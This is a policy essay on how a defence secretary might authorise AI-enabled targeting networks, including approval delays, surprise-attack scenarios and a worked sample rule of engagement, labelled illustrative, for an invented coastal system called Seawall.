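Whenever conditions change and someone has to amend the approval, the force must wait again. Suppose it needs two amendments a week, each takes 12 hours, and it can't use the algorithm while it waits. It would lose use of the algorithm for 24 of the 168 hours in a week, or 14%. If each amendment took three hours, the loss would be less than 4%. If engineers retrained the algorithm every night, as they sometimes did in Ukraine, and every new version needed a 12-hour approval, the force would be unable to use it half the time.

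These figures overstate the time lost if the force can keep working while it waits. Commanders can tighten the limits without asking, and those who want wider limits can usually work within the old ones until they get an answer. The force has to stop only if something has undermined the original approval, such as evidence that the algorithm now mistakes allied tanks for enemy ones. A careful commander should stop in that case anyway.

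The delay does the most damage when engineers have already fixed the problem. If the enemy changes its camouflage and the old version stops working, a force could have a good replacement by morning but not be allowed to use it until evening. *Beyond Targeting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends sending data and evaluation teams to the combatant commands to help them develop and deploy decision-support systems. Such a team could shorten the wait by testing the new version overnight and sending the results with the request, so that officials in Washington don't have to ask for them.

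### The case for speed

Hegseth made the general case for speed in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He described military AI as a race and concluded that "speed wins". He told the department to measure how quickly it deploys AI and to be able to give troops the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

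Most of this concerns how fast AI reaches the troops, not how fast they fire. A secretary could follow the whole strategy and still insist on approving sensitive uses before an operation. However, frequent new models would mean frequent amendments. The strategy also lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove obstacles, so the board might waive some of the tests a secretary would need to make a good decision. The Nation (2026) criticises the strategy for offering no real guidance on how to ensure forces follow the laws of armed conflict.

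In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote a memo making Maven a permanent programme with stable funding. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to put faster AI-enabled decisions at the centre of its effort to link sensors and shooters in combat. That would bring Maven closer to the firing network Kuntz describes.

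The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in 2026 but has not released the text, so outsiders depend on second-hand accounts of a Bloomberg report from June. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the technology company SoftwareSeni, claims that the doctrine moves people from initiating strikes to monitoring strikes that AI initiates, with perhaps only seconds to veto them. The Russian state outlet Sputnik gives a less dramatic account in Chinese. According to its *Pentagon allows AI a bigger role in future military target selection* (2026), the doctrine envisages a possible move to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control, but stresses that people initiate them under the current rules. The reason it gives for the possible move is that the speed of future wars and rivals' success in AI may require fully autonomous systems.

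Neither source is a good authority on American doctrine. The second account fits better with Hegseth's statement to senators that humans make the decisions. If that account is right, the doctrine was written to prepare for a change that has not yet happened, and the secretary still has time to decide which of these systems will need approval.

AI would keep much of its speed advantage even with a human review. Retired general Joseph Votel supports using AI to help select targets because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people can, according to the military news site Task & Purpose. Suppose software cuts the time needed to prepare a target from two hours to two minutes. With a ten-minute review added, the process is still ten times as fast as before. The review becomes a serious handicap only if the enemy can do something important in those ten minutes.

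Kuntz opposes a legal requirement for a person to approve each target, partly because in the surprise invasion that worries her, the enemy might use the delay to hide its forces or fire first. In the fastest cases, such as an incoming hypersonic missile, she thinks trusting the AI may be the only option. Her argument is better than the general claim that speed wins because she identifies what the enemy would do with the extra time. It also supports approving the network early rather than leaving it without approval.

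### The case for slowness

A fast response is dangerous if the threat is not real. Watson imagines a crisis in the western Pacific in which an AI system detects unusual fleet movements near a disputed strait. It combines satellite images, radar and radio signals, and issues an alert that the other side may be preparing to deploy missiles. Other algorithms reposition missile defences and draw up options for striking first. Within minutes, political leaders have a briefing with confidence scores and recommended responses, although nobody is certain what the fleet is doing.

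Watson worries that small data errors can spread quickly through connected systems while leaders on both sides fear that waiting will be fatal. Kuntz also worries about the pressure to fire first, because she expects that the attacker would probably win if both countries had large firing networks.

Slow approval on one side both eases and adds to that pressure. If China knew that the United States needed several hours to authorise its network, it would have less reason to fear a sudden American attack but more reason to think its own sudden attack would succeed. Slow approval is therefore safest when the force can survive a first strike and still respond, which depends more on dispersed ships and hardened airfields than on approval rules.

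When a force attacks faster, a recurring error, such as one caused by outdated target records, also leads to more wrong strikes before anyone finds it. Suppose a fault makes 2% of targets wrong and staff need six hours to find it. At 1,000 attacks a day, the force would carry out 250 attacks in that time, five of them on wrong targets. At 340 a day, it would carry out 85, about two of them on wrong targets, though each strike would be just as likely to be wrong.

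Some senior officers are cautious too. Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, called for a "reality check" on battlefield AI at a conference in Florida in May 2026. He thinks AI could determine which targets to hit but wants people to be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend", according to the Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026). Task & Purpose reports that he compared this to the first person to throw a stone from a sling, who had to trust that it would hit the intended target.

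A slinger who has gained that confidence by practising beforehand can throw quickly, so this is not quite an argument for slow decisions in battle. Bradley also said that a human would always be in the loop when US forces deliver violence. A network that fires automatically would not meet that standard. But witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Approval by someone who has no time to understand a strike does little more than delay it.

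### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to require a five-second window for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement when a mission demanded it, if they notified Congress. The law would exempt defensive systems that must respond without delay.

ARI chose five seconds because research suggests that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Part of this evidence comes from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. Seeing where other cars are is much easier than working out whether a vehicle on a screen belongs to an enemy, so five seconds is probably too short for most targets. ARI describes five seconds as a bare minimum and says that operators also need training and well-designed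 screens.

The proposal would barely slow most attacks. Spending five seconds on each of 1,000 attacks in a day would take 83 minutes of human attention. If half of all targets escape within 30 minutes, a five-second delay would let only about one in 500 escape. The delay matters much more in missile defence, where five seconds is a third of the time an Iron Dome interceptor reportedly takes from launch to impact, so ARI exclude such systems.

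However, this exclusion would probably cover Patriot, the source of much of ARI's evidence. In the first of the 2003 incidents, the operator had less than ten seconds to stop the battery from shooting down a British Tornado. ARI argue that an operator cannot really override a system that quickly, which is hard to reconcile with setting the minimum at five seconds.

The second incident shows that an extra human step can fail even when time is not short. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that someone would have to act before they could fire. A tactical director then ordered the launchers to be ready, apparently meaning only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. The director either did not know that it would fire or forgot under pressure. More time would not have helped much, because the director did not realise that the order was a decision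 to fire.

The five-second rule applies to autonomous attacks, so it would also have changed little in Iran if people approved the strikes, as the Pentagon maintains. Its main value might be to make human involvement the legal default, so that a commander would have to give a reason for removing it. The rule would complement the secretary's approval of an operation but could not replace it, because five seconds is too short to learn an algorithm's error rate.

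### A surprise attack

A surprise attack may come before anyone has planned an operation for the secretary to approve. In Kuntz's example, the invasion force must travel about 100 miles across the Taiwan Strait. At 15 knots, an assumed speed for loaded transport ships, the crossing would take a little under six hours. An approval that took 12 hours would arrive about six hours after the landing.

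Yet the secretary's approval of the algorithm might not delay the response. US units could defend themselves immediately, but they would need authority from the President or the secretary to defend Taiwan's forces or civilians, whether or not they used AI. Approving the algorithm would therefore add delay only if it took longer than the decision to fight. If the President took three hours to decide and the staff had the AI request ready in two, the request would add no delay.

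Staff could not do a proper assessment from scratch in two hours, but they could do most of it in peacetime. The secretary could approve a firing network in advance for a defined contingency, such as troop ships crossing the strait towards Taiwan. Kuntz's idea is to set the conditions for firing well before a crisis, and advance approval would extend it to a war that may never happen.

An advance approval relies on older facts than one given during a crisis. If the secretary renewed the advance approval every six months, its evidence would be three months old on average when a crisis came, and the software or the shipping routes might have changed. Senator Mike Rounds said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that an AI policy can be outdated six months after it is created. The longer an advance approval lasts, the more it resembles the approval a weapon already receives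 before fielding.

False alarms are a more serious danger. Suppose China holds ten large exercises a year that look like the start of an invasion, and invades once in 20 years. That is 200 exercises for one invasion. A warning system that correctly dismissed 99% of the exercises would still raise two false alarms. A network that fired at every alarm would therefore be more likely to start a war than to stop an invasion.

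The secretary should therefore approve the network in advance but leave activation as a separate decision. The slow work, such as measuring error rates and studying civilian shipping, would be finished before the crisis. Officials would then have to decide only whether the invasion was real and whether conditions still matched the approval. If that took 20 minutes, it would use about 6% of the crossing time.

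The 20-minute figure is a guess, but the Pentagon could measure the real time in an exercise. Kuntz already wants commanders to try out AI in realistic wargames. Organisers could include the approval process, call officials at three in the morning without warning, and record how long approval takes. They could also cut communications with Washington halfway through, since an enemy would probably try to do the same.

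Advance approval still fails if the crisis differs from the one planners defined. China might impose a blockade instead of invading, or hide its troops in hundreds of fishing boats among thousands of real ones. The approval for troop ships would not cover the boats, and the algorithm's error rate for warships would be weak evidence of how well it could tell one fishing boat from another. Officials would then have only hours to make a new assessment. If they could not finish in time, the safer choice would be to use the network only against warships and let people choose any targets among the boats, even though some troops would get through.

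## What an authorisation would have to say

An approval given before a crisis needs clear wording, because the officers who rely on it may have no time to ask what it means. Kuntz describes three ways a network can fire: a person controls the shot at the time, a person has set careful conditions for it earlier, or nobody has exercised meaningful control. A vague permission would belong in the last group even if the secretary had signed it. A useful one would state which software, targets and hours it covers, and when the officer at the console should stop.

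### What the model handbooks offer

Two public handbooks help governments draft rules of engagement. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* covers national and multinational rules for training, exercises, war games and operations. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) contains a menu of numbered rules with blanks marked "SPECIFY" for details such as an area, a range or a type of weapon.

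The Sanremo menu runs from warning shots to the destruction of satellites. It has no series on autonomous systems or AI, but it leaves spare numbers for new subjects, and some of its existing rules deal with similar problems.

| Sanremo series | What it controls | Possible use for an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Indirect fire, which needs specific permission if nobody observes it | Require permission for automatic fire that nobody is watching |
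| 31 | How forces identify a target, and whose information they may use | Require a second kind of sensor, or ban an algorithm's output |
| 57 | Force against units that enter a zone or ignore a warning to leave | Confine automatic fire to a marked zone |
| 92 | Naval mines, with separate rules for armed and controlled ones | Treat a weapon that people can switch off differently from one they cannot |

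Series 31, the closest match, lets a government require forces to identify a target by sight and by a chosen number of other means, such as heat or flight path. It also has a rule prohibiting the use of information from a named source, which a government could use to bar an algorithm from identifying targets. But the series has no place to specify a software version or an error rate.

The Sanremo handbook also assumes that, except in self-defence, commanders may not take an action that the rules leave out. Under the American rules, commanders overseas may generally use any lawful weapon that the rules don't restrict. An American measure on an algorithm should therefore begin by prohibiting its use. Otherwise, an officer permitted to use the algorithm in one bay could conclude that the general permission still applies everywhere else.

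### From request to decision

In the Sanremo format, a commander's request must explain why the rule is necessary and what will happen without it. For an algorithm, this means describing how well people could do the job with the same sensors. If people could attack ten ships an hour and the algorithm could attack twelve, the secretary has little reason to accept a new risk.

The staff attach an evidence file, which lawyers and technical evaluators review. The lawyers check that the proposed targets are lawful and that people will be able to make the judgments the law requires in this setting. ICRC (2026) treats such context-specific human assessments as a legal requirement. The evaluators check whether the tests resemble the planned operation. They should work for neither the requesting commander nor the supplier, and their objections should reach the secretary in full, because a summary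 could omit a warning.

*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the research organisation CNA, provides a ready-made checklist of 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems, collected from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. It recommends that commanders use these questions before operations and that doctrine make such checks mandatory. At two minutes each, the full list would take about 19 hours. Evaluators could answer most of the questions in peacetime and leave for later only those that depend on the operation, such as how long it will last and who else will be in the area.

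The secretary can approve the request, refuse it or grant part of it. In the Sanremo handbook's sample exchange, a commander enforcing UN sanctions asks for two new rules. Headquarters allows force against anyone who interferes with the mission, but refuses entry into a neighbouring country's waters because UN diplomacy is under way.

That sample reply also contains an error. Its introduction authorises rule 20C, but the list below authorises 20D. Since 20C was already in force, an officer who read only the introduction would think nothing had changed. The handbook's safeguard is to include in each message the full text of each new rule and a list of every rule in force.

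Persi Paoli and Afina suggest drawing the steps after approval from existing practice, such as the checks drone crews make before a mission, the logs pilots keep and the reviews units hold afterwards.

### The evidence file

Suppose an American task force is helping an ally defend its coast against a landing. This resembles terrain denial, one of three missions for autonomous weapons that US Army War College Press (2026) examines. The task force has a network called Seawall, which uses radar, cameras and heat sensors to classify ships and can fire missiles from launchers on shore. Seawall and all its figures are invented.

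In trials, Seawall labelled the following vessels as landing ships:

| Actual vessel | Sightings | At the standard threshold | At a stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing ship | 400 | 376 (94%) | 320 (80%) |
| Cargo ship | 450 | 2 (0.4%) | 0 |
| Fishing boat | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Car ferry | 50 | 4 (8%) | 1 (2%) |

Seawall mislabelled six of 1,500 civilian vessels (0.4%) at the standard threshold. A summary that gave only this rate would be accurate but would hide the higher risk to car ferries, because two-thirds of the 1,500 were fishing boats, which look nothing like landing ships. Car ferries have the same flat decks and bow doors as landing ships. If ten ferries are at sea and the errors are independent, Seawall has a 57% chance of mislabelling at least one at the standard threshold and an 18% chance at the stricter one.

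Even these figures are uncertain, because with only 50 ferry sightings, the true error rate at the standard threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. The file therefore needs to include an error rate for each type of vessel and the number of trials used to estimate it.

It also needs to compare the trials with the operation, and to propose a response to each difference.

| Condition | In the trials | Expected in the operation | Response |
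|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Over 5 km | Fog on most mornings | Do not use Seawall in fog |
| Waves | Up to 2 m | Up to 3 m | Run more trials off the coast first |
| Ferries | Few | About ten a day | Use the stricter threshold and avoid the ferry route |
| Decoys | Not tested | Likely | Have a person check each group of ships on video |

Staff must write "not tested" for anything that has not been tested, because a blank looks like a clean result. They should also list known failures and explain how Seawall handles unfamiliar types of ship. Kuntz points out that a recognition algorithm needs an "other" category. Without one, if Seawall had no category for hospital ships, it would have to label a hospital ship as another type.

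Enemy deception needs its own trials. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 lists jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a system false signals) among the causes of failure. The task force could give a few sailors a barge, some sheet metal and a week to make Seawall misidentify the barge as a landing ship. If they succeed, the file should describe how. Their failure would be weaker evidence than their success, because the enemy will have more time and money.

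When evidence is missing, the secretary can limit the permission to the conditions tested in the trials, add a human check or wait for more tests. If there are no error rates, Seawall should only display ships and leave people to choose the targets. In an emergency the secretary might still accept a gap in the evidence, but the approval should state what is missing and expire within a day or two.

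### A sample measure

The following measure puts the Seawall evidence into the form of a rule.

> **Measure 0XX: Seawall (an illustration written for this reference; no armed force has issued it)**
>
> 1. **Rule.** The task force may use Seawall to choose or attack targets only as this measure permits.
> 2. **System.** The permission covers Seawall version 4.2 with the settings in the evidence file. Within the limits below, Seawall may classify ships, assign missiles and fire.
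> 3. **Targets.** Seawall may attack only the declared hostile force's landing ships, of the three types pictured in annex A. It may not attack ferries, fishing boats or any ship it labels "other", whatever they carry.
> 4. **Area and weather.** Seawall may fire only into the waters marked in annex B, which exclude the ferry route, and only when visibility exceeds 5 kilometres.
> 5. **Duration.** This measure expires after 30 days. Until then, the combatant commander may activate it for up to 72 hours at a time if a landing force sets out.
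> 6. **Confidence.** Seawall may attack a ship only if its confidence score is at least 0.97, the stricter threshold in the trials. Any commander may raise this threshold, but only the secretary may lower it.
> 7. **Human role.** Before each release, an officer must watch live drone video of the group of ships and confirm that it is a landing force and that no civilian ship is in the target box or within 7 kilometres of it. A release covers one box for up to 10 minutes. The officer must keep watching and be able to stop the firing.
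> 8. **Authority.** The defence secretary approves this measure. The combatant commander may delegate activation to the task force commander, but no lower. The task force commander names the officers who may release fire.
> 9. **Suspension.** The permission is suspended at once if:
>    - anyone changes Seawall's software or settings
>    - Seawall attacks anything outside the permitted classes
>    - a daily check of 100 random labels finds more than five wrong
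>    - the enemy uses a decoy or disguise that the trials did not cover
>    - the officer loses the video or the ability to stop the firing.
>
>    The officer may resume after restoring a lost link. Only the secretary may lift the other suspensions. Any commander may also suspend the permission as a precaution, and may lift that suspension.
> 10. **Records.** The crew must record every label, score, release, stop and shot. The task force must report an attack on a wrong target to the combatant commander within one hour and to the secretary within six. It must report all use of Seawall weekly, including use in self-defence, which this measure does not limit.

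This is much longer than a normal rule of engagement, and Cole and colleagues want rules to be succinct. The first clause could be the numbered rule, with the others attached as "amplification" in the Sanremo format. The officer at the console would need only a card listing the targets, the box, the time limit and the reasons to stop.

### What each clause prevents

The opening prohibition closes the gap that the American default would leave. Under the system clause, approval of one version does not cover the next. The clause also lists what Seawall may do by itself, as INSS recommends, because permission to classify ships could otherwise grow into permission to fire at them. The pictures in annex A also limit the permission, since officers may use "landing ship" more broadly than the engineers who labelled the training data did.

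Fog affects Seawall's cameras and the officer's video at the same time. Suppose that in clear weather Seawall mislabels one ferry in 50 and the officer overlooks one mislabelled ferry in ten. If the errors are independent, both checks fail for one ferry in 500. In fog both error rates rise, often for the same ships, so the officer's check adds less protection when Seawall is least reliable.

The permission has time limits because the evidence for it can go out of date. Stumborg and colleagues warn that a mission's length and geographic spread can invalidate the risk assessment made before it. To renew the permission, the commander has to send a new request that includes Seawall's errors in actual use. If nobody answers in time, the permission ends, so staff should send the request well before the thirtieth day.

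Without the confidence clause, a crew under pressure could lower the threshold to find more targets. Only the trials show how often ships with a score of 0.97 are landing ships; the score does not mean a 97% chance of being right. If 40 landing ships approach, Seawall would miss about eight at first sight under the stricter threshold, instead of two or three, and people would have to find the ones it missed.

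The officer's check keeps Seawall from confirming its own mistakes, because the drone video does not depend on Seawall's labels. Directive 3000.09, in the text CNAS reproduces, already calls for clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. The 7-kilometre margin allows for ships that move after the check, since a ferry at 20 knots covers about 6 kilometres in ten minutes. The officer checks a group rather than each ship, so Seawall still chooses the individual targets and its use remains sensitive.

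The authority clause prevents a lieutenant from activating the network on a hunch. It also prevents a landing from succeeding because the only person authorised to activate the network is in Washington and cannot be reached.

Most of the events that suspend the permission are signs that the evidence no longer applies. The daily check of labels can reveal drift before Seawall fires. If 2% of labels are normally wrong, the check would suspend the permission by chance about once in 65 days. If the error rate rose to 10%, the check would suspend it on about 94% of days. But a random sample of 100 labels may include only a few ferries, so staff should also check every ferry label.

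A strike on the wrong class of ship is a deliberately narrow trigger. The 2012 directive's term "unintended engagement" also covers unacceptable collateral damage. Using that term would catch more failures, but officers in battle could argue for hours about what was unacceptable. They can usually establish much faster that a strike hit the wrong class of ship, such as a ferry.

Commanders can lift their own precautionary suspensions because they might hesitate to stop using a system if they needed the secretary's consent to resume. The records keep a faulty system from looking reliable just because officers caught its mistakes in time.

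### Trying to break it

Drafters can look for weak wording in a measure by applying it to invented situations. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) offers scenarios for analysing lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Five situations cause problems for the Seawall measure.

#### A software update

On the second day, the enemy repaints its landing ships and Seawall stops recognising half of them. Engineers have a fix by morning, but installing it suspends the permission. The secretary could avoid this delay by approving in advance both a version of the system and a test for updates. The combatant commander could then accept a new version if independent evaluators ran it on recorded sightings and found that no error rate had increased.

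Fifty ferries are too few for this test. If the fix raised the ferry error rate from 2% to 6%, the new version would have about a one-in-five chance of making at most one mistake in 50. With 500 recorded ferries and a limit of ten mistakes, that chance falls below one in 1,000. The evaluators would also need new pictures of the repainted ships to check whether the fix works.

However an authorisation is worded, an update can go unnoticed if nobody reports it, for example when a supplier installs it automatically. The launchers therefore need a technical lock that checks the software's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if the software is altered, against that of the approved version.

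#### A stretched target class

The enemy then loads soldiers onto ferries, much like the army in Kuntz's example that starts moving troops in school buses. A ferry carrying soldiers may be a lawful target, and an officer could argue that it has become a landing ship. The words "whatever they carry" rule out that argument. They are needed because Seawall recognises ships by their appearance and cannot tell soldiers from commuters below deck. People may still attack the ferry under the ordinary rules once they know who is aboard.

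Officers could also ask the secretary to add ferries to annex A. More trials would not justify this, however good Seawall became at recognising ferries, because the difficulty is knowing which ones carry troops. The secretary could still approve the change, since the authorisation can only require officers to ask for it.

#### Allies under different rules

The ally might supply one of Seawall's three radars but forbid its own forces to let software choose targets. Cole and colleagues offer a matrix that lists which rules each country's forces may use. In their example of a four-country maritime operation, only one country may board a ship that resists. A matrix for Seawall would need separate rows for supplying data, releasing fire and launching missiles. The measure could also bar allied units from any function their own government had not approved.

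This fails if the ally's government objects to supplying data for such attacks. Seawall merges the radar signals, so nobody can tell afterwards whose data produced a label. In Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, US Air Force planners raise the related question of what legally defines the "nationality" of an autonomous system. The two governments have to settle these questions before the operation. If the ally withdraws its radar during the operation, Seawall no longer has the sensors it had in the trials, so the loss of a sensor should also suspend the permission.

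#### A lost link

The suspension clause lets the enemy stop Seawall from firing by jamming the link between the officer and the launchers. The measure could name a second officer at each launcher site, with a separate camera and a switch that works without the link. That officer could release fire only at ships visible from the site, but during a landing that is much better than not firing at all.

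If the site has no crew, the secretary has to decide whether a launcher that loses its link should stop firing or continue without human control. Persi Paoli and Afina suggest that firing without human control could require a higher level of authorisation, for instance when a swarm of drones attacks a warship. The secretary could approve it as a fallback for one small zone and ten minutes. But an order to stop cannot reach a launcher that has lost its link, so a time limit in the rules of engagement works only if the launcher has been built to enforce it with its own clock.

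#### Secrecy

Outsiders could not check any of this, because the measure would be secret, like most real rules of engagement. Some of the secrecy is necessary, since an enemy who learned that Seawall never attacks ferries could use them to carry soldiers.

The blank form contains no such secrets, so a government could publish it without the figures, just as the handbooks publish model rules. Stumborg and colleagues want their list of risk questions to be as public as possible. After an operation, the Pentagon could also release the number of requests, refusals, suspensions and wrong targets. Congressional staff with security clearances could compare these totals with the logs, which the measure could require the task force to preserve for them. The public would still have to trust people who had seen the evidence and could not discuss it.
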